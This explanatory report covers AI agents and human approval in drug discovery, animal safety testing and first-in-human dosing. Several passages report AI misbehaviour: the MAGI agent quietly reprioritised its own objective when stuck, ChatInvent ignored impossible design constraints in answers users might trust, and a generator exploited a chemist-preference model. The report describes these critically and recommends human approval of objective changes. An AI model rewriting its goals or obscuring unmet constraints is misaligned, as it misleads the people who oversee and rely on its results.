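AstraZeneca's ChatInvent is one of the few published examples of a design agent in everyday use at a large drug company. *Beyond SMILES* (2026) reports a 13-month deployment. Its developers, He and colleagues, began with a single agent but found that it became less reliable as they added tools and instructions. They replaced it with a supervisor design with four specialist agents.

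The Design agent uses REINVENT to generate variants of a molecule and other programs to predict their properties. The Synthesis agent plans how to make a compound and searches for similar reactions that chemists have already carried out. The Analyzer agent filters and plots tables of results. The Utility agent converts drug names and internal codes into SMILES, a text format for chemical structures.

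He and colleagues designed ChatInvent for scientists across the company, including those not trained to run these programs themselves. Users type questions into a web page that resembles ChatGPT, and they can draw molecules on a canvas. A chemist might ask for molecules similar to the cancer drug Gleevec but less fat-soluble. ChatInvent then looks up Gleevec's structure, generates variants, predicts their properties and returns the ones that fit, without asking for approval between steps. The chemist can watch which tools it chooses and see the inputs it gives them.

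The chemist chooses the starting molecule and the limits. *Beyond SMILES* finds no formal method in ChatInvent for balancing several goals or measuring uncertainty, so she also has to make those trade-offs herself. None of the tools that He and colleagues list can order or make a compound, so people still decide what to synthesise. Companies should control who can use such systems, because they could also help someone design harmful compounds.

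The developers list common errors that a user should check for. The agent sometimes tried to solve chemistry problems instead of calling the proper tool. The supervisor agent sometimes cut off long SMILES strings when passing them on, and a shortened string may describe a different molecule. The developers changed how the agents exchange messages to prevent this. ChatInvent also displays molecules as pictures, so a chemist can confirm that the structure is the one she meant.

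Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, tested an open-source version of ChatInvent on 70 questions. A language model graded the answers. The researchers had first compared its grades with those of five experts and found it slightly strict about completeness. ChatInvent called the right tools for 90% of the questions, but only 43% of its answers were complete. The incomplete answers most often left out the location of the file containing the generated molecules.

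This kind of omission is annoying but easy to notice. Granqvist and colleagues also asked the agent for impossible things, such as molecules similar to the cancer drug Tagrisso but with no side effects. The agent often explained why it couldn't complete a request, but it usually ignored an impossible design constraint. A user who doesn't know the constraint is impossible could assume that the listed molecules meet it. This is a drawback of opening expert tools to more people, because the new users are the least able to spot such a mistake.

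These tests show whether ChatInvent follows instructions. They don't show whether projects that use it find better drugs.

### How consistently chemists judge molecules

Several studies have asked medicinal chemists to choose between compounds. An early one took place at the drug company Pharmacia, which was considering adding about 22,000 compounds to its collection. Teams reviewed them in lists of 2,000, and several lists went to more than one chemist, as the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe recounts. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) analysed the choices and found that the chemists agreed little on which compounds to reject.

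In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 chemists which of about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs, were worth developing. One chemist accepted 7% and another accepted 97%. At least three-quarters of the group agreed on only 8% of the fragments, mostly to reject them.

The researchers also scored the similarity of the selections from 0 (entirely different) to 1 (identical). Pairs of chemists averaged 0.28. When the same chemist saw a fragment again in a later batch, the average was 0.52. Chemists were therefore more consistent with themselves than with each other, but not consistent enough to make one chemist's judgement dependable.

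The chemists also misjudged how they chose. They reported using about eight properties on average, but statistical models could reproduce most of their choices from one or two. For one chemist, the most important property was the fragment's size, which that chemist hadn't listed.

At Novartis, Choung, Vianello and colleagues made the task easier by showing chemists two molecules at a time and asking which they would pursue (*Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, 2023). They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in a preliminary round with 9 chemists and 0.32 in another with 14. If both options are equally popular, this means two chemists choose the same molecule about 70% of the time in the first round and 66% in the second. When chemists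 saw the same pair twice, the average kappa between their own two answers was about 0.6.

The team then collected more than 5,000 choices from 35 chemists and trained a model called MolSkill on them. The method resembles chess ratings. Each molecule gets a score, and the gap between two scores determines the probability that a chemist will prefer one to the other:

probability of preferring the better-rated molecule = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

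MolSkill converts the gap between two molecules' scores into the probability that a chemist would prefer the better-scoring one: 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. On pairs it hadn't trained on, it reached an AUC of about 0.74, so it had learned a real but imperfect pattern. When the researchers had a generator maximise the score, they had to stop it before scores exceeded the range in the training data, because it otherwise produced strange or invalid molecules. A generator can therefore exploit a model of chemists' preferences just as it can exploit a model of solubility.

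Choung and colleagues say Novartis uses a model called MolSkill to filter large numbers of compounds without anyone examining them by hand. This saves time, but the model learned which molecules chemists prefer, and nobody checked whether those molecules made better drugs. It also combines the choices of 35 chemists as if they came from one person, although the chemists often disagreed. A chemist who reviews the remaining compounds will see only those that fit her colleagues' average preferences, and may never see an unusual compound that she would have argued for keeping.

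Kutchukian and colleagues caution against treating disagreement as incompetence. Several different drugs can work on the same target, so two chemists can choose different compounds and both be right. None of these three studies followed the chosen compounds to see which succeeded, so they show that another chemist would often have chosen differently, but not that the first chemist chose badly.

In a newer study, the correct answers were known. Srivastava, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Pyrite*, showed five chemists pairs of computer-generated poses (ways a molecule might sit in a protein) and asked which was closer to the pose found by experiment. The chemists had more than ten years' relevant experience on average. On the 265 pairs from more recently published structures, they were right 45% of the time if "about the same" counted as wrong, and 57% of the time if those answers were excluded.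 Random guessing between the two poses would have scored 50%. An AI agent that compared the poses directly reached up to 67%, and one that wrote code to find useful features for a statistical model reached up to 74%.

The comparison put the chemists at a disadvantage. Most of the researchers work for Genesis Molecular AI, which generated the poses and kept only those that looked good by a standard energy estimate. The chemists saw that estimate, and among these poses it pointed to the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The agents could learn from earlier examples that it was misleading. Still, a company will probably get worse results on this task if it has a chemist overrule such an agent.

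### Does the final say improve results?

A 2024 opinion piece in The Medicine Maker argued that a chemist should always have "the final say" over which AI-generated compounds to pursue, to keep the quality of the compounds high. Many companies would agree, but the article does not test the claim.

*FRAGMENTA* (2025) describes a laboratory deployment in which chemists working with an AI agent found 13 molecules that passed a threshold for predicted binding, compared with 7 when chemists passed their feedback to human AI engineers. The result suggests that an agent can turn a chemist's comments into better designs, but it relies on computed binding scores. The study also compares two ways of using a chemist's advice, so it can't show what happens when a chemist can overrule the AI.

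A company could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether a chemist picks better compounds than the AI. From one AI-ranked list of 200 compounds, it could make the 20 with the highest scores and the 20 that a chemist prefers. The laboratory would test them all without knowing which group each came from, and the company would count how many in each group met the project's criteria. It would need to repeat this with several chemists and projects, but the results would arrive within months.

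Until someone does this, the case for requiring approval of every compound in a routine round is weak. Chemists do know things that a model may not, such as yesterday's assay result or the fact that a similar compound clogged the equipment. Their knowledge is probably most useful when the AI proposes molecules unlike those its scoring models were trained on, which is where MAGI's predictions became unreliable. But a veto based on taste can discard good drugs. Lowe (2015) admits to rejecting compounds merely because they were unfamiliar, and gives as a warning the diabetes drug metformin, a small, odd-looking molecule full of nitrogen atoms, from a class that few chemists have explored. Ghislat and colleagues note that some standard automated chemistry filters also reject approved drugs.

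A sensible compromise is to let the agent choose most of the compounds in each round, and to let chemists remove one only for a reason that someone could check, such as that it will react with proteins, and not just because they dislike it. The team could still make one or two of the rejected compounds each round. If these do as well as the others, the chemists should veto less.

### Decisions outside the fast cycle

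Even an edit to the score that looks minor changes the goal of every later round. In one of the GSK projects, MAGI made such a change by itself. Its target was kinetic solubility, which measures how much of a compound stays dissolved when a chemist quickly dilutes a concentrated solution. When progress stalled, the agent gave higher priority to thermodynamic solubility, the amount that dissolves once the solid and liquid reach equilibrium. Its proposals then improved, according to the predictions.

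A chemist might well have approved the change, since the two properties are related. But they can differ for the same compound, and the project still failed its original objective. An agent that can rewrite its goal whenever it gets stuck could make any project look successful. MAGI saves every version of its objectives, so people can at least see what it changed. The project leader should approve a new objective before the next round begins. That would take little time, because a project needs to change its objective far less often than it needs to choose compounds.

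Expensive syntheses should also require separate approval. Most compounds in a round are quick variations on the last ones, but occasionally the best idea needs a long new route that would occupy two chemists for months. Feedback would then be slow, and the money could have paid for dozens of simpler compounds. An agent can estimate the number of steps, but a person who knows what else the chemists could be doing should decide whether the molecule is worth making. The simplest control is to let the agent order freely below a spending limit and make a named chemist responsible for anything above it.

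The cycle ends when the team nominates a clinical candidate. Until then, the team can fix a fault by changing the molecule. Afterwards, even a small change creates a new compound and may mean repeating the safety studies. No regulator tells a company which molecule to nominate, so the company has to decide who is accountable for the choice.

The highest score isn't a sufficient reason to nominate a compound. The score covers only the properties the team thought to include, and the team may have changed their weights several times. The leading compound also probably looks better than it is, even if all its results were measured rather than predicted, because a team that picks the best of 300 compounds tends to pick one whose measurement errors were favourable. Before the committee meets, the laboratory should make a fresh batch of the compound and repeat the decisive assays.

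The committee should also see the strongest alternative, preferably from a different chemical family so that the two are less likely to share a hidden fault. If the kidney team is choosing between molecules A and B, its members should know that the ranking depends on the weight given to potency, and debate that weight directly. The research director should then sign for the choice and record why the other molecule was not chosen. If the chosen molecule fails in animal tests, the company will need to know whether that reason still holds before it turns to the alternative.

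Companies also need to watch how they reward nominations. A research director with an annual quota has a reason to nominate a compound that still needs two more rounds of work, and AstraZeneca's experience with numerical goals suggests that quotas do create this pressure. An AI agent that fills the pipeline faster will add to the pressure, because there will always be another molecule with a good score ready for the committee.

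## Animal studies and other safety tests before human trials

After a company nominates a drug candidate, it must test how the compound affects a living body before any volunteer takes it. The company could decide how much to leave to AI when selecting targets and designing molecules, but the law generally determines who must approve an animal study and who is responsible for the results. AI can advise these people, and in a few cases regulators accept a computer prediction in place of a laboratory test.

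### What the tests must show

The FDA requires pharmacology and toxicology data before a trial can start, but federal law doesn't list exactly which tests a company must run or in which species. In practice, companies run a common set of tests covering general toxicity, the drug's intended action and its effects on vital functions, according to the FDA's *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026).

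For a tablet like the kidney programme's, toxicologists usually dose one rodent and one non-rodent species, such as rats and dogs, every day for at least as long as the trial will last. They want to know the highest dose that causes no harm, which organs are damaged first above that dose, and whether the damage heals when dosing stops. They also check the heart, breathing and nervous system, and test whether the compound damages DNA. The trial team uses the results to set the first human dose and decide what to monitor. Studies of cancer risk and most studies of pregnancy come later.

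### Where AI enters

Toxicologists can use AI before they order any animals. The FDA's 2025 *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* describes models that learn to predict toxicity from molecules known to have caused harm. It also describes simulations of how a body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug. The FDA may waive some animal studies based on these simulations.

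AI can also search a company's old studies to help toxicologists choose doses and decide which organs to watch. In *From Archives to Decisions*, Zheng, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) describe DiscoVerse, a system of AI agents at the drug company Roche. They gave it 15,762 documents on 180 molecules, about 10,000 pages per molecule, some of them scans more than 40 years old. Separate agents search animal studies, clinical studies and records of company strategy, and the system links each finding to its source.

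Experts who didn't know where the answers came from judged that DiscoVerse had retrieved at least 99% of the relevant findings on seven test questions. Between 71% and 91% of what it returned was correct, depending on the question. For safety work, false alarms are better than missed findings, because a toxicologist can open the linked report and discard a false alarm but can't check a finding she never sees. The 99% figure needs some caution, since no one can tell what a search has missed without knowing what an archive of this size contains.

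Software can calculate how many animals a study needs. Suppose a dose harms one dog in five. A group of five dogs has a 67% chance of including at least one affected animal, and a group of ten has an 89% chance. Software could also replace the untreated control group with records of untreated animals from earlier studies. In a study with four equal groups, this would use a quarter fewer animals. But if the laboratory has since changed its feed or anaesthetic, the toxicologist could mistake the effect of that change for an effect of the drug.

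During an animal study, cameras and sensors in the cages can track movement, eating and drinking, and alert staff at any hour if a rat stops moving. The alert should go out without anyone's approval, because a delay could prolong suffering. A veterinarian then has to decide whether to treat the animal or kill it humanely.

After an animal study, pathologists examine the animals' tissues under a microscope. If they take 40 tissues from each of 80 rats, they have 3,200 samples to read, so a program that marks suspicious areas could save them weeks. But if they look only at the samples the program marks, nobody will see a lesion that it missed. They should read all the tissues from the highest-dose and control groups themselves, and use the program mainly to decide where to look more closely.

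### Who approves the study and who answers for it

In the European Union, Directive 2010/63/EU requires a public authority to approve each animal project in advance. The authority must first obtain an evaluation that weighs the animals' likely pain and distress against the expected benefit to people, animals or the environment. Many countries give much of this work to ethics committees. The directive also forbids an animal procedure if EU law recognises another way to get the same result, so an evaluator may have to refuse a study that the company wants and its software recommends.

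Under the US Animal Welfare Act, a committee at each research institution reviews proposed animal studies. Its members must include a veterinarian and someone with no other connection to the institution. The committee checks whether the researchers have considered alternatives and will minimise pain, and managers can't overrule a refusal. Unlike the EU's rules, the US regulations don't require a formal weighing of harm against benefit. They also exclude rats and mice bred for research, although a separate policy covers these animals in work funded by the federal health agencies. A privately funded company therefore needs committee approval for a study in dogs but may have no federal duty to seek it for a study in rats, though many companies do so anyway.

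Both systems also require a veterinarian. In the EU, the designated veterinarian advises on the animals' welfare and treatment. In the US, the attending veterinarian must have the authority to ensure adequate care, and researchers must consult a veterinarian when planning a painful procedure. The veterinarian's duty can conflict with the study's needs, since the company may lose two weeks of data if a sick dog is killed early. A monitoring system the company set up to protect the data would be poorly suited to resolving that conflict.

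The third person is the study director. Safety studies that support a human trial generally have to follow good laboratory practice (GLP), which US regulations and EU directives make binding. GLP requires a single scientist to control the study and take responsibility for its conduct and final report. She approves the plan and signs any change to it. If an AI agent raised a dose halfway through because the animals seemed well, it would be changing the plan without the required approval. A separate quality assurance unit inspects the work, but she remains responsible even if it approves.

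An AI recommendation can't legally replace any of these approvals, because the law assigns the tasks to qualified people and to public bodies or committees. Human judgment is also needed in practice. The software can calculate that five more dogs would raise the chance of seeing the harm from 67% to 89%, but someone has to decide whether that improvement justifies using them. No measurement can settle that question, and nobody can undo the harm to the animals if the answer is wrong.

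Committees that review animal research may not decide well. In *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) took 150 proposals already reviewed by American committees and had a second committee review each one. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict. This is worse than the chemists' disagreements over molecules, and it weakens the claim that human approval protects animals consistently. AI could help with the parts of the review that have checkable answers, such as whether the applicant has searched properly for alternatives. This would give the committee more time for the ethical question. The committee should record its reasons so that others can compare its decisions.

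### ICH M7, a prediction that regulators accept

The best example of a computer prediction that regulators accept comes from ICH M7, a guideline by the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets shared technical standards for drug regulators. M7 covers impurities, the traces of other chemicals that manufacturing leaves in a drug. A few of these can damage DNA and might cause cancer. The process works as follows:

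1. The company lists the impurities it has found or expects from the synthesis, and looks for existing test results.
2. For an impurity with no results, it runs two programs that predict the outcome of the Ames test, in which researchers expose bacteria to a chemical and count the mutations. One program applies rules that experts have written about dangerous chemical groups. The other finds statistical patterns in past test results.
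3. If neither program finds a warning sign, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it.
4. If a program does find one, the company can run the Ames test or limit the impurity as if it were mutagenic. For long-term treatment the usual limit is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of one in 100,000 over a lifetime.
5. An expert can review any prediction and explain why the company should accept or reject it. This matters most when the programs disagree or can't give a clear answer.

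The two programs complement each other because they tend to make different errors. A rule may be too broad and flag a harmless relative of a dangerous chemical, while a statistical model may be unreliable for a structure unlike those in its training data.

Suppose the kidney tablet contains an impurity with an aromatic amine, a nitrogen group attached to a ring of carbon atoms. The rule-based program flags it because enzymes can turn many such amines into a form that binds to DNA, but the statistical program predicts no mutations. To resolve the conflict, the toxicologist examines what triggered the warning. She sees that a second group on the ring pulls electrons away from the nitrogen, which should make the dangerous form less likely to appear. She then finds three closely related compounds with the same two groups, all negative in properly conducted Ames tests. She overrules the warning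 and records her reasons for the regulator to examine.

If she had found no such relatives, the chemical argument alone would have been too weak, and she should have ordered an Ames test. The company could instead have accepted the usual limit, which is 15 parts per million for a once-daily tablet with 100 mg of drug.

Some evidence supports using both the second program and the expert. Honma and colleagues (2019), in *Improvement of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) tools for predicting Ames mutagenicity*, tested prediction programs on about 12,000 chemicals. Most programs found more than half of the mutagens, but a single program would still miss many. Dobo and colleagues (2012) surveyed eight drug companies about their own impurity assessments. Software alone was right about 94% of the chemicals it cleared, and adding an expert's review raised this to 99%. That would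 reduce the number of missed mutagens from 60 to 10 per 1,000 cleared chemicals. These results probably show expert review in a favorable light, because the survey used the companies' own data and this measure doesn't count the harmless chemicals that experts flagged unnecessarily.

M7 is a good model for using predictions elsewhere, but few other safety questions are as easy to answer by prediction. The programs are used for one narrow question, their developers have thousands of known results to learn from, and a quick laboratory test can settle a doubtful case. Many nitrosamines are still exceptions, because they are potent enough to need stricter limits. M7 also saves fewer animals than one might expect, because the prediction replaces a test on bacteria.

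### The FDA's plan to reduce animal tests

In its April 2025 roadmap, the FDA said it wants animal studies to become the exception in safety testing within three to five years, and eventually hopes to need no conventional animal tests. The replacements, which it calls new approach methodologies, include computer models, cultured human cells and organ chips (small devices that hold living human cells in flowing fluid). Scientists and lawyers interviewed for The Capitol Forum's *FDA's Plan to Reduce Drug Testing on Animals May Take Longer* doubted that the whole industry could change so quickly.

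The FDA began with monoclonal antibodies, large protein drugs that often behave differently in animals. A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys or other primates, which can cost up to $50,000 each, or about $7 million in total. In December 2025, the agency's draft guidance proposed letting companies skip the usual six-month primate study if they had a three-month study and a written assessment of all the other evidence. A May 2026 draft on biological cancer drugs would, in some cases, let companies use only rodents or replace a three-month primate study with such an assessment (FDA, 2026).

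The March 2026 draft guidance explains how a company can show that a non-animal method is reliable. The company defines the method's context of use, shows that it represents the relevant human biology, documents its technical performance and demonstrates that it helps with the regulator's decision. A company using a liver model, for example, should show that the model contains the right types of liver cell and performs their normal functions. The developer of an organ chip should check that the device doesn't absorb the drug, because absorption would lower the dose that reaches the cells.

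Where an established test exists, the FDA recommends showing that the new method identifies risk at least as well. But FDA staff may consider a method that nobody has formally validated if it addresses a specific concern and they weigh it with the other evidence. This flexibility is useful, though it leaves a lot to individual reviewers' judgement.

The FDA's March draft is not binding and only encourages companies to use human-based methods. *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), the agency's progress report on the roadmap's first year, overstates the draft's effect by saying it makes these methods the new default. The report also counts AIM-NASH, the first AI tool the FDA has qualified for drug development, as progress. AIM-NASH helps pathologists score liver biopsies from people in clinical trials, so it doesn't replace an animal study.

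The report is more candid about what is missing. Validated alternatives exist for skin sensitisation (allergic reactions of the skin) and mutagenic impurities, but not for developmental toxicity or the effects of long-term dosing. The FDA's *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, an online table, gives more detail on what the agency's drug centre will accept:

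| Safety question | What the FDA accepts or encourages |
|---|---|
| Allergic skin reactions | Several combinations of non-animal tests |
| Eye and skin irritation | Models built from human cells |
| Disturbed heart rhythm | Human heart cells can replace an animal study for some cancer drugs; for other drugs they are supporting evidence |
| A single large dose of a small molecule | No separate study if other dosing studies already cover the risk |
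| Cancer risk | A written assessment can replace the two-year rat study in some cases |
| Harm to a fetus | Several alternative tests together, if they give at least as much confidence as current studies |
| Long-term toxicity of a small molecule | Drug levels can be measured during the general toxicity studies; no non-animal replacement listed |

The kidney tablet is a small molecule that patients would take for years, so the last row matters most, and it offers the company very little.

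On 21 September 2026 the FDA issued a direct final rule, a procedure for changes it expects to be uncontroversial. The rule replaces phrases such as "animal tests" in the drug regulations with "nonclinical tests", which covers both animal and non-animal methods. The FDA (2026) says the rule doesn't ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. Congress had already made clear in 2022 that non-animal data could support a first human trial, so the rule mainly removes wording that suggested otherwise.

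The rule isn't in force yet and could still be withdrawn. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and National Law Review gives 4 February 2027 as the planned start date. If the FDA receives significant adverse comments, it will withdraw the rule and restart through the slower standard process, using a proposed rule that it published at the same time. Companies could still submit non-animal data in the meantime. The *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), which the U.S. House of Representatives passed in July, would require the agency to make this kind of change. Campaigners still want the bill, and Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) calls the new wording only the beginning.

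### How accurate the alternatives are

The FDA's roadmap says that one organ chip, the Liver-Chip, correctly identified 87% of drugs that had injured patients' livers, but it gives no sample size. The figure comes from Ewart and colleagues (2022), who tested 27 drugs on 870 chips. The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of drugs than on the number of chips. Even if all but one of the 27 drugs had been toxic, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 95%. The chip did not wrongly identify any harmless drugs as toxic, but the study included only a few.

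Evidence for the skin tests is better, because researchers can compare their results with human reactions and with those of the older mouse test. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes standard test methods, describes an approach that uses up to three laboratory tests and accepts the result that two of them agree on. For heart rhythm, Passini and colleagues (2017) simulated the effects of 62 drugs on a varied population of human heart cells.

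Animal tests need the same scrutiny. Olson and colleagues (2000) took 150 drugs that had proved toxic in people and checked whether the animal studies had shown the same kind of harm.

| Method | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liver-Chip | 27 drugs | Found 87% of drugs toxic to the liver |
| OECD's two-out-of-three skin approach | 55 substances with human data | Found 89% of allergens; cleared 88% of harmless substances |
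| Mouse skin test | 56 substances with human data | Found 94% of allergens; cleared 22% of harmless substances |
| Simulated heart cells | 62 drugs | Classified 89% correctly for rhythm risk |
| Rodent and non-rodent studies together | 150 drugs toxic to people | Showed 71% of the human toxicities |
| Rodent studies alone | The same 150 drugs | Showed 43% of the human toxicities |

The skin percentages imply only eight or nine harmless substances, so the mouse test's 22% is a very rough estimate. The Liver-Chip's 87% and the animals' 71% don't show that the chip is better, because the chip had to detect one kind of injury, while the animal studies covered every organ. Olson and colleagues also counted only drugs that had reached people, so they left out compounds that companies dropped because animal tests had revealed a serious danger.

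### Does human caution prolong animal use?

Senior FDA officials argue that regulators should stop treating animal tests as the default because they predict human reactions poorly. On this view, cautious reviewers and companies are harming animals and failing to protect patients. This argument has some merit. A reviewer who waives an animal study may be blamed if a volunteer is hurt, but is unlikely to be blamed for requesting an unnecessary study. Companies may also run animal studies because they assume the regulator wants them. The FDA's online table should help, since companies can check in advance when they can do less animal testing.

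The agency weakens its case by overstating the evidence. Both the roadmap and the progress report state that over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals fail to win approval, mostly because of problems with safety or effectiveness. But many drugs fail because they don't work, which toxicity studies aren't meant to predict. The figure also leaves out the dangerous compounds that animal tests stopped.

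The FDA's strongest example is TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys tolerated at up to 500 times the planned human dose. In 2006 it caused life-threatening immune reactions in all six volunteers who received it. The target works differently in monkeys, so a larger monkey study probably wouldn't have helped. The FDA says that tests with human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions, but in the same passage it cites a 2015 paper by Vessillier and colleagues whose title describes whole-blood tests as "poorly predictive" for TGN1412. Some newer human-cell tests may work well, but using human cells doesn't guarantee that a test is reliable.

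The main argument for caution is that some toxicity involves several organs. According to National Law Review, the FDA accepts in its September rule that animal studies may remain important for such cases. For example, the liver might convert the kidney drug into a by-product that damages the heart. Separate liver and heart chips could both look normal because the heart cells would never be exposed to the by-product. Or the drug might lower blood pressure so much that the kidneys receive too little blood, which a dish of kidney cells can't show. Developers can connect several chips, but they have to choose which organs to include, whereas an animal study can reveal harm in an organ that nobody thought to test.

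This risk justifies keeping animal studies for long-term toxicity, where the FDA says no validated replacement exists, but not for skin allergies, where the alternatives have done well. A toxicologist should therefore decide test by test. For the kidney tablet, she could use predictions for the impurities, skip the separate single-dose study, keep the repeated-dose studies in two species, and run a liver chip alongside them. If the chip showed damage and the animals did not, she should investigate before the trial, since the animals may process the drug differently from humans.

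Submitting both kinds of data would also help settle the wider argument. In the roadmap, the FDA suggested a randomised study of new drugs comparing three and six months of animal testing, with and without AI. It also planned to track how often a new toxicity first appears in people. The progress report doesn't mention such a study, and the tracking it plans is of animal use. Unless the FDA counts the toxicities that first appear in people, it may not know whether the new tests are as safe, even if it can show that they saved thousands of animals.

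## Judging risk to trial participants

After the animal studies, the trial team knows a dose that seemed harmless in rats and dogs. A physician must then decide how much of the drug to give the first person, and how much to give the next. Mistakes often show within hours, but the drug can't be removed once a volunteer has taken it. Companies have long used formulas to calculate doses, and they now use AI to find participants, read biopsies and sort side-effect reports. A person should approve every step that exposes someone to more risk, but there is a good case for letting software pause dosing without approval.

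### From animal data to a first dose

One way to calculate a first human dose starts with the highest dose at which animals showed no harmful effects, called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). Toxicologists convert this to an equivalent human dose, which is lower per kilogram because small animals need more drug for their weight to reach the same exposure. They then divide the result by a safety factor, usually ten or more.

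The other way starts from what the drug is meant to do. Pharmacologists use human cells, animal studies and computer models to estimate the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), which is the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in a person. They also estimate the pharmacologically active dose, which is usually larger and should produce the drug's intended effect.

The two methods can give different starting doses. Suppose dogs tolerated 10 mg of the kidney drug per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 1.8, the standard conversion for dogs, gives about 5.6 mg per kilogram in people. A tenfold safety factor reduces this to 0.56 mg per kilogram, or about 33 mg for a 60 kg adult. But the pharmacologists expect the drug to block the enzyme effectively at only 20 mg. Under EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), healthy volunteers should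 start below the active dose unless the company has a robust scientific reason to go higher. The company might therefore start at 5 mg.

Choosing the safety factor also takes judgement. The EMA expects companies to consider how new the drug is, whether its effects wear off, how steeply they increase with the dose, and how well staff could detect harm to the organs at risk. It also wants companies to compare exposure, meaning how much drug reaches the body, and not just milligrams. Computer models are useful for this, and the company has to include its methods and calculations in the trial protocol. But if the enzyme behaves differently in dogs and humans, even a precise simulation based on dogs will be wrong for humans, so a scientist has to decide whether the dog is a suitable guide.

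### What went wrong with TGN1412

TGN1412, the antibody that monkeys had tolerated at 500 times the human dose, shows what can happen when people get that decision wrong. The drug activates T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a receptor called CD28. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat autoimmune disease and a cancer of the immune system.

TeGenero started at 0.1 mg per kilogram, which was cautious by the usual method. The monkeys' NOAEL was 50 mg per kilogram, and applying the standard conversion for monkeys and then a tenfold safety factor would have allowed about 1.6 mg per kilogram, 16 times as much.

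A calculation based on the drug's effect would have given a very different answer. A simple formula estimates the share of receptors that a drug occupies:

share occupied = C / (C + K)

The fraction of receptors a drug occupies is C/(C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. A British expert group later estimated that the first dose of TGN1412 had occupied about 86% to 91% of the CD28 receptors. For drugs that stimulate important body systems, companies often aim for no more than 10%. C is nine times K at 90% occupancy and one-ninth of K at 10%, so the dose should have been about 81 times lower. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* describes a laboratory method that gave a lower estimate of about 45% to 80%. By that estimate, the dose was still roughly 7 to 36 times too high for the 10% standard.

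*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) lists the MABEL among the methods used to set the dose, which is hard to reconcile with a dose that occupied at least about half of the receptors.

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men at a private trial unit in London received infusions ten minutes apart, six of TGN1412 and two of a placebo. Within 90 minutes, all six men given TGN1412 were reacting to a surge of cytokines, the chemicals that immune cells use to signal to each other. Twelve to 16 hours after the infusions, they were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006, *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial*).

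Starting the infusions only ten minutes apart was a separate mistake from the dose. The eighth infusion began about 70 minutes after the first, and headaches started 50 to 90 minutes after each infusion. Attarwala writes that the first volunteer was already unwell when staff treated the last. If staff had given the drug to one man and waited two hours, they would probably have spared the other five.

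Attarwala notes that there had been warnings. Cytokine levels rose moderately in the monkeys, and TeGenero's own briefing document for investigators mentioned a possible cytokine reaction. The company had also done too few tests on human cells. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of methods for converting animal doses, attributes the different responses in humans and monkeys to how CD28 is distributed on their T cells.

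People had reviewed this trial at every stage, and regulators in Britain and Germany had approved it. The British regulator's inspectors later found shortcomings in medical records and a physician's qualifications, but no fault in the trial procedures or the manufacture of the drug. The approvals gave the volunteers little protection because everyone had accepted that a dose far below the one that was safe in monkeys must be safe in people. A program that calculated the dose from the monkey data would have made the same mistake. The reviewers needed to ask how much of the drug's target the dose would affect in a person.

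CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* summarises the British expert group's advice. For novel and potentially higher-risk drugs, staff should treat one person first and wait long enough for a reaction to develop. When a drug affects the immune system, starting with patients may also be better than starting with healthy volunteers.

### BIA 10-2474 and the European rules

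In January 2016, one volunteer died and five others were hospitalised during a Phase I trial in France, as RAPS (2016), an organisation for regulatory professionals, reported. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocked an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. Earlier volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, or up to 20 mg a day for ten days, without serious harm. The six volunteers who died or were hospitalised were in the next group, which took 50 mg a day.

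One man in that group fell ill and went to hospital on the evening of his fifth day of treatment. The next morning, staff gave the other five another dose. French inspectors later criticised the trial unit for not finding out enough about his condition before doing so. A panel of French experts also questioned the size of the dose. Much smaller amounts already blocked the enzyme almost completely, so a higher dose could add risk but was unlikely to add much benefit.

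The EMA first issued guidance on these trials in 2007, after TGN1412. It revised the guidance after the French trial, and the new version took effect in February 2018.

| Mistake | What the EMA now expects |
|---|---|
| TGN1412: the company based the first dose on the animals' NOAEL | Start healthy volunteers below the active dose, and use the MABEL where there is more uncertainty |
| TGN1412: staff treated volunteers ten minutes apart | In each group, give the drug to one person first, then observe and review the results before treating the rest |
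| BIA 10-2474: the dose went far beyond what the enzyme required | Set a maximum exposure in advance, taking into account when the drug fully blocks its target |
| BIA 10-2474: staff kept dosing after a volunteer fell ill | Stop dosing when a rule in the protocol requires it, and tell investigators and participants about a safety problem before the next dose |

For healthy volunteers, the protocol should require dosing to stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but non-serious reactions in the same group. Staff should compare the exposure limit with the highest level in any volunteer, because the average can be safe even when one volunteer absorbed twice as much as the others. The protocol can allow extra time for a safety review, but shortening the review requires a formal amendment.

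The EMA also wants the protocol to name the members of any safety review group and describe their roles. The group has to write down its conclusions before the trial moves on, and the company should consider including experts from outside the study. Like the EMA's reflection paper on AI, this guideline is advisory, but an investigator who wants to stop a trial can still cite it.

### How an algorithm and a committee choose the next dose

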